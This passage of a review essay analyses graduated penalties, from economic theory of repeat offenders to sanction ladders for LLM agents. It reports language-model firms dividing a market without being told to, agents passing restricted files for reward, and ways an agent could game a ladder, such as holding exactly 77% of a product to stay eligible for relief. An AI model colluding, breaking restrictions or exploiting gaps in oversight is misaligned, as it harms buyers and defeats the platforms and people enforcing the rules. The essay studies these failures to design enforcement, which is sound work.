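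The fines became nearly draconian when the money went back to the users. A fine then costs the group nothing overall, so the planner can use heavy ones to teach users faster. But a suspension loses the work the suspended party would have done, so a platform that values an agent's legitimate work has some reason to keep suspensions short.

In the voting version, two parties propose schedules and the users elect the one they expect to benefit from more. The loser then revises its proposal, but the winner has no reason to improve its own. Oddly, users paid more for taking 3 than for taking 4, and they paid 2.70 for taking only 1. Voting still led most users to take 2. This counts against the idea that communities converge on graduated penalties just because their members choose the rules, although these voters could not discuss proposals as real villagers can.

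Zosh and colleagues graduate fines only by harvest size and leave penalties for repeat offenders to future work. Their planner's output also doesn't show how close the runner-up was, so a flat schedule might do almost as well in the third row.

### Why a repeat offence might deserve a heavier penalty

Economists have found it surprisingly hard to explain why a third offence should cost more than a first. In *Crime and Punishment* (1968), Gary Becker treats an offender as somebody who weighs the gain from a crime against the expected penalty, which is the probability of getting caught times the size of the penalty. If an act does harm $h$ and the authorities catch a share $p$ of offenders, the right fine is

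$$F = \frac{h}{p}$$

An act that does $100 of damage calls for a fine of $400 if one offender in four gets caught. The offender's history doesn't affect the fine, because the third offence does as much damage as the first. *Escalating Interest in Escalating Penalties* (Miceli, 2012), a review of the literature, compares repeat crimes on this view to buying the same product again.

Becker's formula also suggests that an authority could save on detection by raising the fine. That can fail where users watch each other. Li and colleagues describe a game by Weissing and Ostrom in which one irrigator may steal water while the next in line decides whether to watch. Suppose watching costs $c$, catches a thief with probability $\mu$, and earns the watcher a reward $w$ for each thief caught. Watching is worthwhile only if theft is more common than $c/(\mu w)$, so theft settles at about that rate. With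 a cost of 1, a probability of one half and a reward of 10, the rate is 20%. A heavier fine doesn't change this rate, because irrigators respond by watching less. The problem is smaller for a platform that automatically logs every request.

In *The Optimum Enforcement of Laws* (1970), George Stigler gave a reason to graduate penalties by seriousness, which he called marginal deterrence. An offender should always have more to lose by committing a worse offense. Suppose somebody can gain 20 from a small theft or 40 from a large one, and the expected penalty is 15 for either. The large theft leaves him 25 ahead and the small one only 5, so he commits the large one. If the expected penalty for the large theft rises to 38, it leaves him only 2 ahead, and he does better with the small one.

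Graduated penalties can also weaken marginal deterrence if they increase only with an offender's record. Someone who will be expelled for their next offence, however minor, faces no extra penalty for committing a serious one instead.

The best-known argument for graduating penalties by record is in Polinsky and Shavell's *On Offense History and the Theory of Deterrence* (1998). In their model, people can offend in two periods, and a conviction in the first raises the sanction in the second. Anyone tempted to offend early therefore risks both the immediate penalty and a higher one later. Suppose half of all offenders are caught and the fine is the maximum of 100, except that a first-time offender in the second period pays only 80. For someone who would offend again anyway, a record adds 10 to his expected later penalty. His first offence then costs him an expected 55, compared with 50 if records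 didn't matter.

But Miceli points out that no individual's fine rises in this model. A repeat offender pays the maximum both times, and the lighter fine goes to people who didn't offend in the first period. This supports a discount for good behaviour, but not starting with a warning.

Warnings make more sense if first offences are often accidents, a possibility that Miceli traces to Stigler. *Escalating Penalties for Repeat Offenders* analyses this case for people with limited wealth. Somebody who deliberately offends twice and is caught both times pays the same total whether the fines are 10 and 90 or 50 and 50. But a law-abiding person who breaks the rule once by accident pays 10 instead of 50. Escalation therefore makes obeying the law more attractive without making crime cheaper for the persistent offender. However, the best fines increase with each offence only if the gain from the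 crime is large, and decrease if it is small.

Miceli's own model starts from an authority that can't tell how tempted each person is. No feasible penalty deters some of them, and punishing them costs money. A heavy first penalty may therefore waste money, and it could be cheaper to tolerate first offences and punish only the second. Let $h$ be the harm from an offence, $q$ the share of people whom no penalty deters, and $k$ the cost of imposing a penalty heavy enough to deter everybody else. The total costs per person over two periods are then:

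| Scheme | Cost | Example: $h=10$, $k=20$, $q=0.5$ |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing for a first offence, full penalty for a second | $h+q(h+k)$ | 25 |
| Double penalty for a first offence, nothing for a second | $2q(h+k)$ | 30 |
| No penalties at all | $2h$ | 20 |

Escalation beats the declining scheme in this example, as it does whenever undeterrable people are common and punishment is expensive. AI agents that ignore penalties seem to fit that description. However, Miceli sets aside the option of having no penalties. According to the formulas, the cost of escalation always lies exactly halfway between the cost of the declining scheme and the cost of no penalties, so escalation can never have the lowest cost of the three. The model therefore supports escalation only for an authority that has already decided to punish somebody.

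Offenders may also get better at evading detection with experience, a case Mungan (2010) studies in *Repeat Offenders*. If a beginner gets caught half the time and a practised offender a quarter of the time, the practised offender's penalty has to be twice as large to keep the expected punishment the same. But Miceli notes that the authorities may watch known offenders more closely, which would make them more likely to get caught and reduce the need for a heavier penalty.

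Overall, the theory gives only qualified support to raising penalties with an offender's record. *A Model of Optimal Fines for Repeat Offenders* (Polinsky and Rubinfeld, 1991) distinguishes four cases according to what people gain from offending. A heavier fine for the second offence may be best in one case and a lighter fine in another, while in the remaining two the fine should stay the same. Nearly all the theoretical arguments also assume that offenders look ahead and expect their record to follow them.

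Incapacitation is an exception. It is a form of containment, since imprisoning people whom penalties don't deter still stops them from offending for a while. Miceli objects that this can't explain why fines increase. The objection has less force for a platform that uses suspensions instead of fines, because a longer suspension of an agent that penalties don't deter prevents more harm.

### What false accusations do to each system

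The harshest strict rule in game theory is the grim trigger, under which everyone cooperates until somebody cheats, and after that nobody ever cooperates again. Li and colleagues give the condition for it to work:

$$\delta \ge \frac{T-R}{T-P}$$

Here $\delta$ is how much a player values the next round relative to this one, $P$ is the payoff when everyone cheats, and $T$ and $R$ are again the payoffs from cheating alone and from general cooperation. With $T=10$, $R=6$ and $P=2$, players have to value the next round at least half as much as the current one. That is a low requirement, so permanent retaliation seems like an easy way to keep order.

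Strict penalties do more harm when monitors make mistakes. A poor harvest caused by the weather can look like cheating by a neighbour, and under a strict penalty a single misreading ends cooperation for good. Suppose each of ten honest members faces a 2% chance of a false accusation in every round. The chance that nobody is accused in a given round is $0.98^{10}$, or about 82%. On average, cooperation collapses in the fifth or sixth round, and the chance that it lasts for 50 rounds is about 1 in 24,000. Players who foresee this also have less reason to cooperate, since the value they must place on the next round for cooperation to be worthwhile rises from 0.5 to about 0.61.

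Expelling only the accused member is a large improvement, because the others can continue. But if one accusation is enough for expulsion, each honest member's chance of surviving 50 rounds is $0.98^{50}$, or about 36%, so the rule removes about 64% of honest members. A ladder that expels on the fourth accusation removes only about 2% of them.

This leniency also lets real violators stay longer. The last column below is for a hypothetical party that breaks the rule in every round and gets caught half the time.

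| Accusation that leads to expulsion | Honest users expelled within 50 rounds | Average rounds before a constant violator is out |
|---|---|---|
| First | 64% | 2 |
| Second | 26% | 4 |
| Third | 8% | 6 |
| Fourth | 2% | 8 |

Whether graduated penalties justify six extra rounds of violations depends on how much harm each violation does. They probably do for an agent that sends too many requests, but if an agent might delete a shared database, a single violation could outweigh all the benefits of graduated penalties. Early warnings and short suspensions can reduce the harm by deterring the violator or limiting what it can do before it is excluded. In some simulations of software agents, exclusion is the only penalty, so the number of accusations needed to exclude an agent matters a great deal.

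This argument for graduated penalties holds even if violators never remember a penalty, care about it, or reform, because the benefit goes to honest users. It does depend on a record that stays attached to the right party. Otherwise violators never reach the fourth step, and graduated penalties protect them as well as honest users.

The result also depends on the number of rounds. Over 500 rounds, an honest user can expect ten false accusations, and expulsion on the fourth would remove about 99% of honest users. A farmer who takes a turn at the canal every two weeks would need about 19 years to complete 500 rounds, but an agent that sends one request a minute would complete them in under nine hours if the platform checks each request separately. For agents, old entries in the record therefore have to expire, or the threshold has to depend on the rate of violations instead of the total.

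All these figures depend on the assumption that false accusations occur at random. But a faulty detector could mistake the same harmless habit for a violation every time, such as the way one agent formats its requests. That agent would reach the harshest penalty in a few rounds without breaking any rule, and adding more penalty levels would not help it unless somebody checked the accusations along the way.

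## The view that escalating penalties can govern AI agents

A sanction ladder protects honest users from false accusations even if violators ignore every penalty. Some researchers go further and claim that AI agents will mostly keep the rules if the penalties for breaking them reliably outweigh the gains. Their best evidence is an experiment in which a ladder of warnings, fines and suspensions sharply reduced market-sharing between simulated firms run by language models. The experiment is good evidence that agents respond to enforcement of some kind, but much weaker evidence that the penalties need to escalate.

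### Payoffs in place of shame

In Ostrom's villages, shame and reputation gave small fines much of their force. *Institutional AI*, the theory paper that accompanies the market experiment of the same title, accepts that AI systems may have no reliable equivalent. It treats this as a reason for more formal enforcement, since designers who can't count on an agent's conscience have to rely on penalties alone.

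The argument assumes very little about agents. An agent that pursues profit or a high score on its task already compares its options by what they yield. It has to count a fine as part of the result, but it doesn't have to feel bad about it.

The companion paper also borrows a distinction from Ostrom and the political scientist Sue Crawford between norms, which state who must do what and when, and rules, which add an "or else". "Firms must set their output independently" is a norm, and it becomes a rule once breaking it brings a fine. On this account, an instruction in an agent's prompt is only a norm, so an agent under pressure to meet a target may override it.

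Public rules might also be easier to check than agents. Agents that behave well alone can behave badly together, so verifying 100 agents directly would mean examining 4,950 pairs. A rulebook takes the same effort to check however many agents it covers. This advantage is probably smaller than it looks, because somebody still has to watch the agents, and catching a joint violation such as price-fixing requires some of the same pairwise comparison.

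None of this explains why penalties should start light. Li and colleagues, like Ostrom, see light first penalties mainly as information. *From Firms to Computation* (2025) argues that agents that plan ahead will avoid building up a record even if the first penalties are mild. Its example is a prisoner's dilemma in which each defection brings an extra penalty of $\lambda k$, where $k$ is the number of times the player has defected and $\lambda$ sets the severity.

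The view that escalating penalties can govern AI agents seems only partly right. Suppose each defection gains an agent 3, $\lambda$ is 2, and the count of past defections starts at zero. The first defection carries no penalty, the second a penalty of 2, and the third a penalty of 4. An agent that foresees this does best to defect twice and then stop, because a count of two does it no harm unless it defects again. The scheme usefully limits each agent to two violations, but it gives the agent an incentive to commit both. If old defections drop off the count, as the paper suggests they could, the agent can profitably defect again. To deter a planning agent from its first violation, the record itself must have consequences, such as closer monitoring or worse terms.

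### The penalties available for agents

In *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems*, Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid (2026) adapt competition authorities' penalties into three types of penalty that a platform could apply to agents.

Score penalties lower a number that the agent is trying to raise or that other parties use to choose whom to deal with. A platform might deduct points, reject an output and make the agent try again under tighter limits, or reduce a trust score so that the agent wins fewer valuable transactions. Capability penalties take away something the agent can do, such as calling a tool, reading shared memory or messaging other agents. Participation penalties restrict its access to the system. A platform might first limit an agent to a few trading partners or a walled-off test market, then suspend it for a fixed period, and finally ban it permanently.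 The World Bank uses the same kind of penalty on companies. It barred Colas Madagascar for two years over collusion and fraud in an airport project.

The platform can escalate any of these penalties by deducting more points, removing more tools or lengthening the exclusion, either after repeated violations or as it becomes more confident that a violation took place. Most accounts of village sanctions don't mention escalation based on confidence, but it suits automated detectors, which often produce a probability instead of a yes-or-no answer.

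A ban restricts an agent regardless of its goals, but a lower score changes its behaviour only if the score affects something it pursues. Idowu and colleagues report an encouraging result by Chica and colleagues (2024), who studied simple pricing programs that learn by trial and error, updating an estimate of what each price earns. Without penalties, these programs learned to collude. When Chica and colleagues subtracted a penalty each time a program priced above the market average, collusion fell towards zero as the penalty grew. But that penalty automatically lowered the estimates that determined the programs' choices. A deployed language model usually receives a fine as text, which changes its behaviour only if the model reads the text, treats it as true and acts on it.

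Banned agents can return as new ones. Idowu and colleagues also warn that investigators may struggle to show which agent caused a joint outcome. Aggressive penalties might also deter agents from legitimate cooperation, because whether coordination is helpful or collusive depends on context.

### An experiment with two firms

The market experiment in *Institutional AI* gave language models a reason to break a rule and then varied how the rule was enforced. Two firms, each run by a model, sell the same two products over many rounds. In each round a firm decides how much of each product to make, up to 100 units in total. The setting copies an earlier study by Lin and colleagues (2024), in which each firm makes one product for $40 a unit and the other for $50, and the two firms' cheap products differ. The price of a product depends on the total quantity $Q$ that both firms make:

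$$P = 100 - \frac{Q}{2}$$

If the firms compete, each makes about 47 units of its cheap product and 27 of the other. Both prices settle near $63, and each firm earns about $1,444 a round. If they instead divide the market, with each making 60 units of its cheap product and none of the other, both prices rise to $70 and each firm earns $1,800 a round, about $356 more.

The firms can't talk to each other. Each model sees quantities, prices, profits and market shares from up to 30 past rounds, and keeps written notes on its plans and what it has learned. In Lin and colleagues' study, models in this position divided the market without anyone telling them to.

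Enforcement starts with a detector called the Oracle, an ordinary program that uses fixed thresholds and no language model. It checks for firms that change their output in the same direction at the same time, outputs that stay suspiciously similar over several rounds, a product that one firm dominates, and a firm that concentrates on one product. The researchers set the thresholds to keep false positives low and accepted that the Oracle would miss some collusion in the early rounds.

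A second program, the Controller, then moves firms up and down a published ladder:

1. **Active.** The firm trades normally.
2. **Warning.** The firm receives a public notice and loses no money.
3. **Fined.** The firm loses 35% of a round's profit, then 75%, then 100%, with a minimum fine of $200.
4. **Suspended.** The firm produces nothing for a fixed period, for example five rounds.

Warnings and suspensions expire. A fined firm can return to good standing after a clean period. It can also earn a credit with two clean rounds in a row and use it to lower its fine by one level. A firm can hold at most three credits, which decay over ten rounds.

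Fined firms get no relief while the market's Herfindahl index, which measures concentration as the sum of squared market shares, is above 0.65. The index is 0.5 when two firms split the market evenly and 1 for a monopoly. Competition in the example above gives about 0.54. A split of 77% to 23% gives 0.65, so a firm can regain its standing while still dominating its product.

### The deterrence condition

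The researchers chose this design to satisfy their own version of the deterrence condition:

$$pS \ge \Delta\pi$$

Here $\Delta\pi$ is the extra profit per round from dividing the market, $p$ is the probability of a penalty, and $S$ is its expected cost, including any later suspension. With the figures above, $\Delta\pi$ is $356. For each penalty, the table shows how often the Oracle would have to catch a firm for that penalty alone to cancel the gain. The suspension costs the firm five rounds of competitive profit.

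| Penalty | Cost to the firm | Detection rate needed |
|---|---|---|
| Warning | $0 | No rate is high enough |
| Fine of 35% | $630 | 56% |
| Fine of 75% | $1,350 | 26% |
| Fine of 100% | $1,800 | 20% |
| Five-round suspension | $7,222 | 5% |

If the Oracle catches 30% of violations, only the second fine cancels the gain, because its expected cost is $405, compared with $189 for the first. A flat fine of 75% would satisfy the condition from the first round, so the condition gives no reason to start with a warning or a smaller fine. Escalating penalties need some other justification, such as protection against false accusations.

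Collusion may also be an unusually easy target for penalties. While its rival sticks to the division, a firm can raise its profit from $1,800 to $2,000 by adding 20 units of the rival's product. It holds back only if it expects the rival to retaliate. A fine for colluding therefore adds to a short-term incentive the firm already has. In a commons, the short-term incentive is to break the rules. An agent that sends too many requests to a shared database gains immediately, and the penalty has to outweigh that gain on its own. So even a clear success against collusion might not carry over to fisheries, canals or servers.

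### What the ladder changed

The researchers used three small, fast models from 2025: GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash. They paired each model with itself and with each of the others, and ran every pairing 15 times under each of three conditions, for 90 runs per condition. The first condition had no rules against collusion. In the second, each firm's prompt prohibited collusion, but nothing enforced the prohibition. In the third, the firms were subject to the ladder of escalating penalties.

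Each run received a collusion tier from 0 (no evidence) to 4 (severe), based on how far the firms' specialisation and the market's concentration exceeded the competitive level. A run counted as severe if, for example, one firm's specialisation was more than 2.5 times the competitive level.

| | No rules | Written prohibition | Ladder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean collusion tier | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |
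| Severe collusion (tier 4) | 50.0% | 44.4% | 5.6% |
| Strong or severe (tier 3 or 4) | 71.1% | 68.9% | 24.4% |
| Mild (tier 1) | 11.1% | 11.1% | 47.8% |
| Mean total profit | $79,829 | $76,711 | $66,815 |

This effect is large, and all six pairings improved under the ladder. The written prohibition had mixed results. With it, the mean tier fell from 3.20 to 2.40 for pairs of Grok-4 Fast but rose from 2.93 to 3.60 for pairs of GPT-5 Mini.

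Over the 90 runs, the Controller issued 303 warnings, 427 fines and 12 suspensions, imposing at least one penalty in 81 of the runs. It refused another 244 requests for suspension because the suspected coordination had not lasted long enough. On average, the first penalty took effect around the fifth round.

Fines outnumbered warnings, so warnings alone didn't settle most matters. In one case, a published notice to a firm run by GPT-5 Mini listed a latest fine of $1,442, at the 100% rate, and a total of $3,028.20 paid. Those amounts match three fines of 35%, 75% and 100% on the same $1,442 profit, which suggests that the first two fines had not changed the firm's output. The third fine came in round 11. By round 25 the firm had received no more fines, but it still had no clean rounds on its record.

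The collusion tiers are based on how the firms split the products, not on what buyers pay, so they don't directly measure harm to buyers. In Lin and colleagues' experiment, the firms often settled at around 80 units of one product and 5 of the other. At those quantities the price would be $57.50, lower than under competition, and each firm would earn slightly less than by competing. The tiers would still class this as severe collusion. Profits fell by 16% under the ladder, but fines also reduce profits. The experiment is therefore better evidence that the firms obeyed a rule against dividing the market than that buyers gained.

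### How much of the effect came from escalation

None of the three conditions had a flat penalty. The comparison is between a complete system of monitoring, notices, fines and credits and no enforcement at all, so a system that charged 75% for every offence might have done as well or better.

Before the main experiment, the researchers ran trials that varied a few features of the ladder, including how long a firm's fine level persisted. If the level lapses at once, every fine is a first fine, so varying its duration comes close to testing whether the record matters. But they used these trials to choose the final settings, and the paper doesn't report the results. The companion paper compares a two-state system (active or suspended) with ladders of three and four states, but only by argument. It suggests that a single penalty might deter cautious agents from competing legitimately, while aggressive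 ones treat the occasional suspension as a business expense. It also concedes that content moderation may call for immediate suspension, because a gradual response could allow irreversible harm.

The notices are another possible explanation. In every round, each firm's prompt included its current status, its rival's status and how to return to good standing. A fined firm's prompt also included its penalty rate and the total it had paid. The models kept their own notes, but they didn't need to remember a penalty because the institution reminded them of it before each decision. A platform that suspends an agent and sends one message to its operator doesn't provide these repeated reminders. The result therefore applies to agents that reliably receive reminders, and it doesn't show that an agent would apply the lesson of a warning in its next session without being reminded.

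The notices also included advice to diversify across products and a count of each firm's clean rounds, whereas firms under the written prohibition read the same text every time. Some of the improvement may have come from this feedback rather than from the deductions. A condition with the same notices but no deductions would separate the two effects.

Text alone can change how agents use a shared resource. Abdullah X (2026), in *Multi-Agent AI Safety as an Institutional Design Problem*, had four agents request shares of 100 units of computing capacity, with an automatic cap of 30 units each. Among self-interested agents that needed less than 30, requests for exactly 30 rose from 0 to 7 out of 256 when the agents knew the cap. Among agents told to maximise everyone's welfare, they rose from 2 to 16. A short instruction to request only what the task needed, with no penalty attached, reduced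 both figures to zero.

The size of a penalty probably matters more than whether it escalates. In *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* (2026), a language model acting as a "Warden" fined firms in a price-setting game. The fines were generally a few percent of profit and had only a minor effect on collusion. In the two-product market above, a 3% fine would cost a colluding firm $54, far less than the $356 it gains, even if the Warden caught every violation. The games and enforcers were different, so the comparison is imperfect, but the weak effect of small fines is consistent with the deterrence condition.

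A fine may also need to grow with the offence, as Stigler's argument for marginal deterrence implies. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) draws on a model by the economist Joseph Harrington in which a cartel risks detection while it sets its prices. In the model, fixed fines alone don't affect the price the cartel eventually settles on, but damages that grow with the overcharge lower it. The fines in *Institutional AI* are a share of profit, so they also grow with the gain. But if every collusive plan is equally likely to be detected, these fines reduce the profit from each in the same proportion, and the most profitable plan remains the most profitable. Such a fine works by making collusion as a whole worse than competing.

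### Whether written rules really fail

The case for penalties rests partly on the failure of the written prohibition. *Institutional AI* concludes from this failure that agents under pressure to optimise don't reliably follow declared rules. Other experiments suggest that whether agents comply depends on the rule and the situation. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) found that pricing agents responded to a simple instruction to avoid collusion. It adds that firms may have no incentive to include such an instruction and that regulators may be unable to verify it, which are good reasons to want enforcement anyway.

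The clearest counterexample comes from the main experiment by Abdullah X. An agent holding a restricted file could pass it to an outside specialist, which brought the highest reward but violated the restriction. Each condition had 384 episodes. Agents violated the restriction in 46 episodes when they had no written rule, and in 27 when they had a brief one. Agents given a detailed rule never violated the restriction or tried to. The detailed rule stated that summarising or relabelling a file doesn't lift the restriction, and it listed the routes the agent could use instead.

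Two differences might explain the contrast. In the file experiment, the agent could obey by asking for approval and earn 9 instead of 10, whereas a firm that stops dividing the market gives up about a fifth of its profit. The prohibition in the market experiment also combined two requirements that were in tension, a ban on specialisation and an instruction for each firm to set the quantities that maximised its own profit. It seems sensible for a designer to write a detailed rule with a permitted alternative first, and then add penalties where an agent would still lose a lot by obeying.

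### Sanctions that agents can interpret and recover from

Some researchers who favour institutions for agents think penalties get too much attention. In the 2026 position paper *Multi-Agent AI Systems Need Institutional Design, Not Just Model-Level Alignment*, Guzman Piedrahita, Jin and colleagues argue that societies of agents don't simply need more punishment. They distinguish the sanction from the arrangements that make it interpretable, legitimate, proportional and reversible. They want researchers to look for problems such as punishment cascades and failures of repair.

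The market ladder does well on some of these criteria. Its notices made each penalty easy to interpret, and firms could regain their status. Its proportionality is more doubtful, because a firm's first detected offence led to a warning whether the division was slight or complete, so penalties depended mainly on the firm's record. Reversibility was also limited, since firms could not appeal against a fine based on a mistake. The firms had no part in making the rules either, although it is unclear whether an agent behaves differently when it sees rules as legitimate.

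These questions are testable. The position paper proposes experiments that vary the models, the resource, the mix of agents, the enforcement method and the routes to repair. *Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI* (Törnberg, 2026) similarly proposes running matched populations of agents under different rules, and treats principles drawn from human institutions as hypotheses. This method could be applied to the market experiment by giving the same firms a flat fine in one set of runs and an escalating fine with the same average cost in another.

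Designers could also make the agents better at responding to sanctions. Gillian Hadfield, a scholar of law and economics, proposes building agents with what she calls normative competence, the ability to recognize a sanction, work out which of the agent's actions caused it, and adjust what the agent does next. This is difficult because many sanctions are implicit. A supplier agent whose orders fall has to work out whether customers are punishing a late delivery, objecting to its prices or just buying less.

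In the formal version of this idea, the agent doesn't know which rules a community enforces, so it considers a range of possibilities and updates them as it sees who gets punished for what. It is competent to the extent that its results match those of an agent that knew the rules from the start. If the only way to discover a rule is to break it and be penalized, even an ideal learner falls short of that standard. Light first penalties therefore serve a purpose unrelated to shame, which is to limit the agent's loss from an unavoidable first mistake. The benefit is smaller where agents can look the rules up, and Hadfield and her colleagues also propose public services that an agent could consult before it acts.

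Hadfield and her colleagues distinguish competence from normative compliance, which means following the community's rules even when a violation would probably go unpunished. They measure compliance by counting the punishable acts an agent commits beyond those expected under the community's rules, whether or not it is caught. An agent that breaks a rule ten times and is caught twice has two penalties on its record but ten violations in this count. A competent but noncompliant agent would be good at finding gaps in a sanction ladder. In the two-firm market, it could learn to hold exactly 77% of its product, just enough to stay eligible for relief.

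## The view that penalties should contain agents, not deter them

The firms in the market experiment read their penalties and adjusted, but suspending an account stops an agent from sending requests through it even if the agent does neither. On the containment view, each step of a sanction ladder is useful because it reduces the harm an agent can do next and alerts its operator, even if the agent learns nothing.

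### Johnson's ladder, step by step

*Deliberative Curation* develops this view in the most detail. Johnson describes a shared knowledge base in which the platform itself enforces every sanction, from a warning, through a rate limit and suspended privileges, to a ban.

The rate limit matters because agents can otherwise contribute with almost no effort. The suspended privileges could include the right to review entries or to dispute accepted ones. Johnson's heavier weighting of coordination and abuse also makes sense for containment, since a rigged vote can damage many pages rather than the single page affected by a bad entry.

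Agents and operators can look up the rules and their current sanctions on a status page. This partly replaces memory, because an agent that starts afresh can find out that it is under a restriction. The restriction applies whether or not the agent or its operator checks the page, and Johnson accepts no excuse from either for not checking.

The protocol treats broken agents separately. An agent that submits duplicates, makes formatting errors or votes at random goes into quarantine, where its votes count for less and its contributions go into a low-priority queue. An operator can also start the quarantine by reporting a fault. Quarantine adds nothing to the agent's record, so a repaired agent can return to full participation. An agent that isn't repaired by a deadline moves to the ordinary ladder, because reviewers would otherwise waste time on it indefinitely.

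Quarantine and a rate limit restrict an agent in much the same way, but a system concerned only with harm still has a reason to separate them. Past abuse is a reason to expect more abuse, while a bug that the operator has fixed is only weak evidence of future harm.

Notifying the operator only at the higher steps seems late. A notice takes almost no effort to send, and an operator who hears about a fault at the first step might fix it before the platform has to restrict anything.

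Other software applies a ladder within a single task. *AgentLTL* (2026) describes a framework that checks an agent's tool calls against written rules and has four settings for violations:

- **Tolerate.** The software logs a warning and runs the call.
- **Block and warn.** It stops the call, but if the agent's very next call is identical, it treats the repetition as a deliberate override and runs it.
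- **Soft block.** It stops the call and explains why, then ends the run after a set number of blocked attempts.
- **Hard stop.** It ends the run at once. The main experiments did not use this setting.

Under a soft block, the software keeps the count, so the block doesn't depend on the agent's memory. The override rule is riskier because an agent stuck in a loop also repeats the same call word for word, and the software would run that call as a deliberate override.

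### What Johnson's simulation did test

Johnson simulated 100 agents reviewing 1,000 entries over 500 rounds, with 30 runs in each of two scenarios. Malicious agents made up 10% of the population in one and 20% in the other. No agent in any run reached the first step of the ladder, and removing the ladder left every reported result unchanged to three decimal places.

The results nevertheless include a false positive rate for sanctions of 3.3% in the milder scenario and 6.8% in the harsher one. Johnson defines this rate as the share of honest and broken agents that reach the second step or higher. That share must be zero if no agent reached the first step, and the same two rates appear in the runs without a ladder. The figures therefore don't show how often the ladder would punish sound agents.

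The simulation does offer some support for a different kind of containment. Agents whose votes often disagreed with the final decision lost voting weight, whether or not they noticed. When Johnson turned this weighting off, the share of accepted entries that were good fell from 82.6% to 79.4% in the milder scenario and from 80.7% to 73.8% in the harsher one. Johnson suggests that the weighting may have dealt with bad agents before they accumulated enough violations to be sanctioned, or that the sanction thresholds may have been too lenient.

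### Software institutions before language models

Computer scientists were building sanctions into populations of software agents long before language models. *Axiomatisation of Socio-Economic Principles for Self-Organising Institutions* (Pitt, Schaumeier and Artikis, 2012) translates six of Ostrom's eight principles into the Event Calculus, a logic for working out what is true after a sequence of events.

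Under their rules for graduated sanctions, when a monitor reports that an agent took more than its allocation, the agent's offence count rises by one, and the head of the institution may set its sanction level to match. An agent with a level above zero has no power to request resources. The head can later reset the level to zero, but the offence count stays, so the next offence brings a higher level. A successful appeal lowers both numbers.

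An agent without this power can still send a request, but the institution ignores it. The agent may still be physically able to take the resource, so a ladder of this kind contains the agent only if it has to go through something the institution controls.

Pitt and colleagues tested the rules on 120 agents, 100 of them members of the institution, that drew on a shared resource for up to 500 steps. Half the members were prone to take up to 20% more than their allocation, and 5% of members took the wrong amount by accident. Monitors checked 10% of members at each step. An agent was shut out for 5 steps after a first offence, 10 after a second and 15 after a third, and was expelled after a fourth. The table shows how much of the resource the agents obtained in total.

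| Rules for members | Resource obtained (thousands of units) |
|---|---|
| No monitoring | 765 |
| Monitoring, expulsion for a first offence | 1,000 |
| Monitoring, graduated exclusion | 1,537 |
| Monitoring, graduated exclusion, appeals | 1,581 |
| Theoretical maximum | 2,002 |

Pitt and colleagues found that graduated exclusion beat expulsion for a first offence by 54%. The strict rule expelled many members who had only made mistakes. However, sanctioned agents could also revise their behaviour and become more compliant, so some of the gain came from reform. Agents that do not learn would not produce that part of the gain.

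An earlier experiment on ostracism, *Friends No More* (Perreau de Pinninck, Sierra and Schorlemmer, 2006), removes that complication. It simulated networks of 100 agents for 1,000 rounds, in which agents found partners through their neighbours and played a prisoner's dilemma. Violators cheated every time and never changed strategy. Some of the other agents were enforcers. They refused to deal with any agent that had cheated them, stopped introducing it to their neighbours, and warned the agents that had arranged the meeting.

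Agents suffered fewer violations when there were more enforcers, even though no violator ever reformed. Blocking worked best in tree-shaped networks, probably because a tree has only one path between any two agents, so a single enforcer on that path can cut a violator off. In the other networks, violators often found a path around the enforcers and cheated each other.

This is good evidence that containment can work without deterrence, but it is not evidence for graduated sanctions, because each enforcer permanently blocked a violator after one offence. Permanent blocking also had few drawbacks in the simulation, because enforcers never accused anyone falsely and violators could not return under new names.

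### When graduated exclusion wins

Blackledge, Papaoikonomou and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivising Participation With Exclusionary Sanctions*, compared graduated exclusion with two alternatives. In their game, 90 agents fight through up to 60 levels, each with a stronger enemy than the last. A third of the agents are selfless, a third collective-minded and a third selfish. The group agrees on who must fight or defend, and its members share out weapons, shields and potions after each victory. An agent that breaks the agreement can lose its share for a number of levels.

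Exclusion hurts the group as well as the offender, because an agent without weapons or a shield is less useful in the next fight. Blackledge and colleagues varied the length of exclusion from 0 to 10 levels and averaged how far the group got over 30 runs at each setting. They tried three schemes:

- **Fixed.** Every offence brings the same exclusion.
- **Dynamic.** The leader lengthens the exclusion by one level for unusually healthy offenders and shortens it by one for unusually weak ones.
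- **Graduated.** Each repeat offence adds one level, up to a maximum.

With fixed exclusion, groups got furthest at a length of 4. When exclusions were shorter, agents that avoided fighting wasted the weapons, and when they were 7 or longer, too few agents were armed. Dynamic exclusion did better than the others at very short lengths but also failed at long ones. Under graduated exclusion, results improved as the maximum length rose to 5, then stayed level. All three schemes did equally well at a length of about 4.

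Blackledge and colleagues conclude that graduated sanctions are the best strategy where exclusion is both necessary and harmful to the group. Their results support a narrower claim, that a designer who sets the maximum far too high loses little if sanctions are graduated. An agent that offends three times misses 30 levels if the fixed length is 10, but only 6 under graduated exclusion with a maximum of 10, because it serves 1, 2 and 3. A well-chosen fixed length works just as well as graduation. Graduation is therefore useful to a platform that can't run trials to find the right length, as Blackledge and colleagues also point out.

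Their main explanation for the plateau is that agents excluded in short instalments can pick up equipment in between, so the group keeps more useful fighters. This has little to do with deterrence. They add that the breaks may also give offenders time to change strategy, but the experiment doesn't separate the two effects.

### Telling malfunction, refusal and abuse apart

Suppose an agent has to release its lock on a shared database after ten minutes but holds it for an hour. Its software may have crashed, it may have decided to finish repairing a damaged table because stopping halfway would have destroyed data, or its operator may want to keep competitors out. The platform can limit the agent's access to locks before it knows the cause, but it has to know the cause before it decides what to record and when to lift the limit.

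Johnson's protocol treats random errors as a sign of malfunction, and errors that consistently favour one side or depend on the quality of the entry as a sign of intent. In *Disobedience in Normative Multi-Agent Systems*, Slavkovik, Yu and colleagues (2026) instead consider what reasons an agent gives, whether it acts openly and whether it accepts the penalty. They distinguish unintentional violations from four kinds of deliberate ones.

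| Kind | Example | What identifies it | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unintentional violation | An agent that didn't know the rule | An excuse that the evidence supports | A milder response and clearer rules |
| Justified exception | A driverless taxi speeds in a medical emergency | A justification that the evidence supports | No penalty, but the breach stays on file |
| Civil disobedience | Activists post banned health images to get the ban changed | Open protest and acceptance of the penalty | A penalty, and a review of the rule |
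| Trolling | A rich owner's car always speeds, to show that fines don't matter | Open provocation without reasons | A penalty, and no influence on reform |
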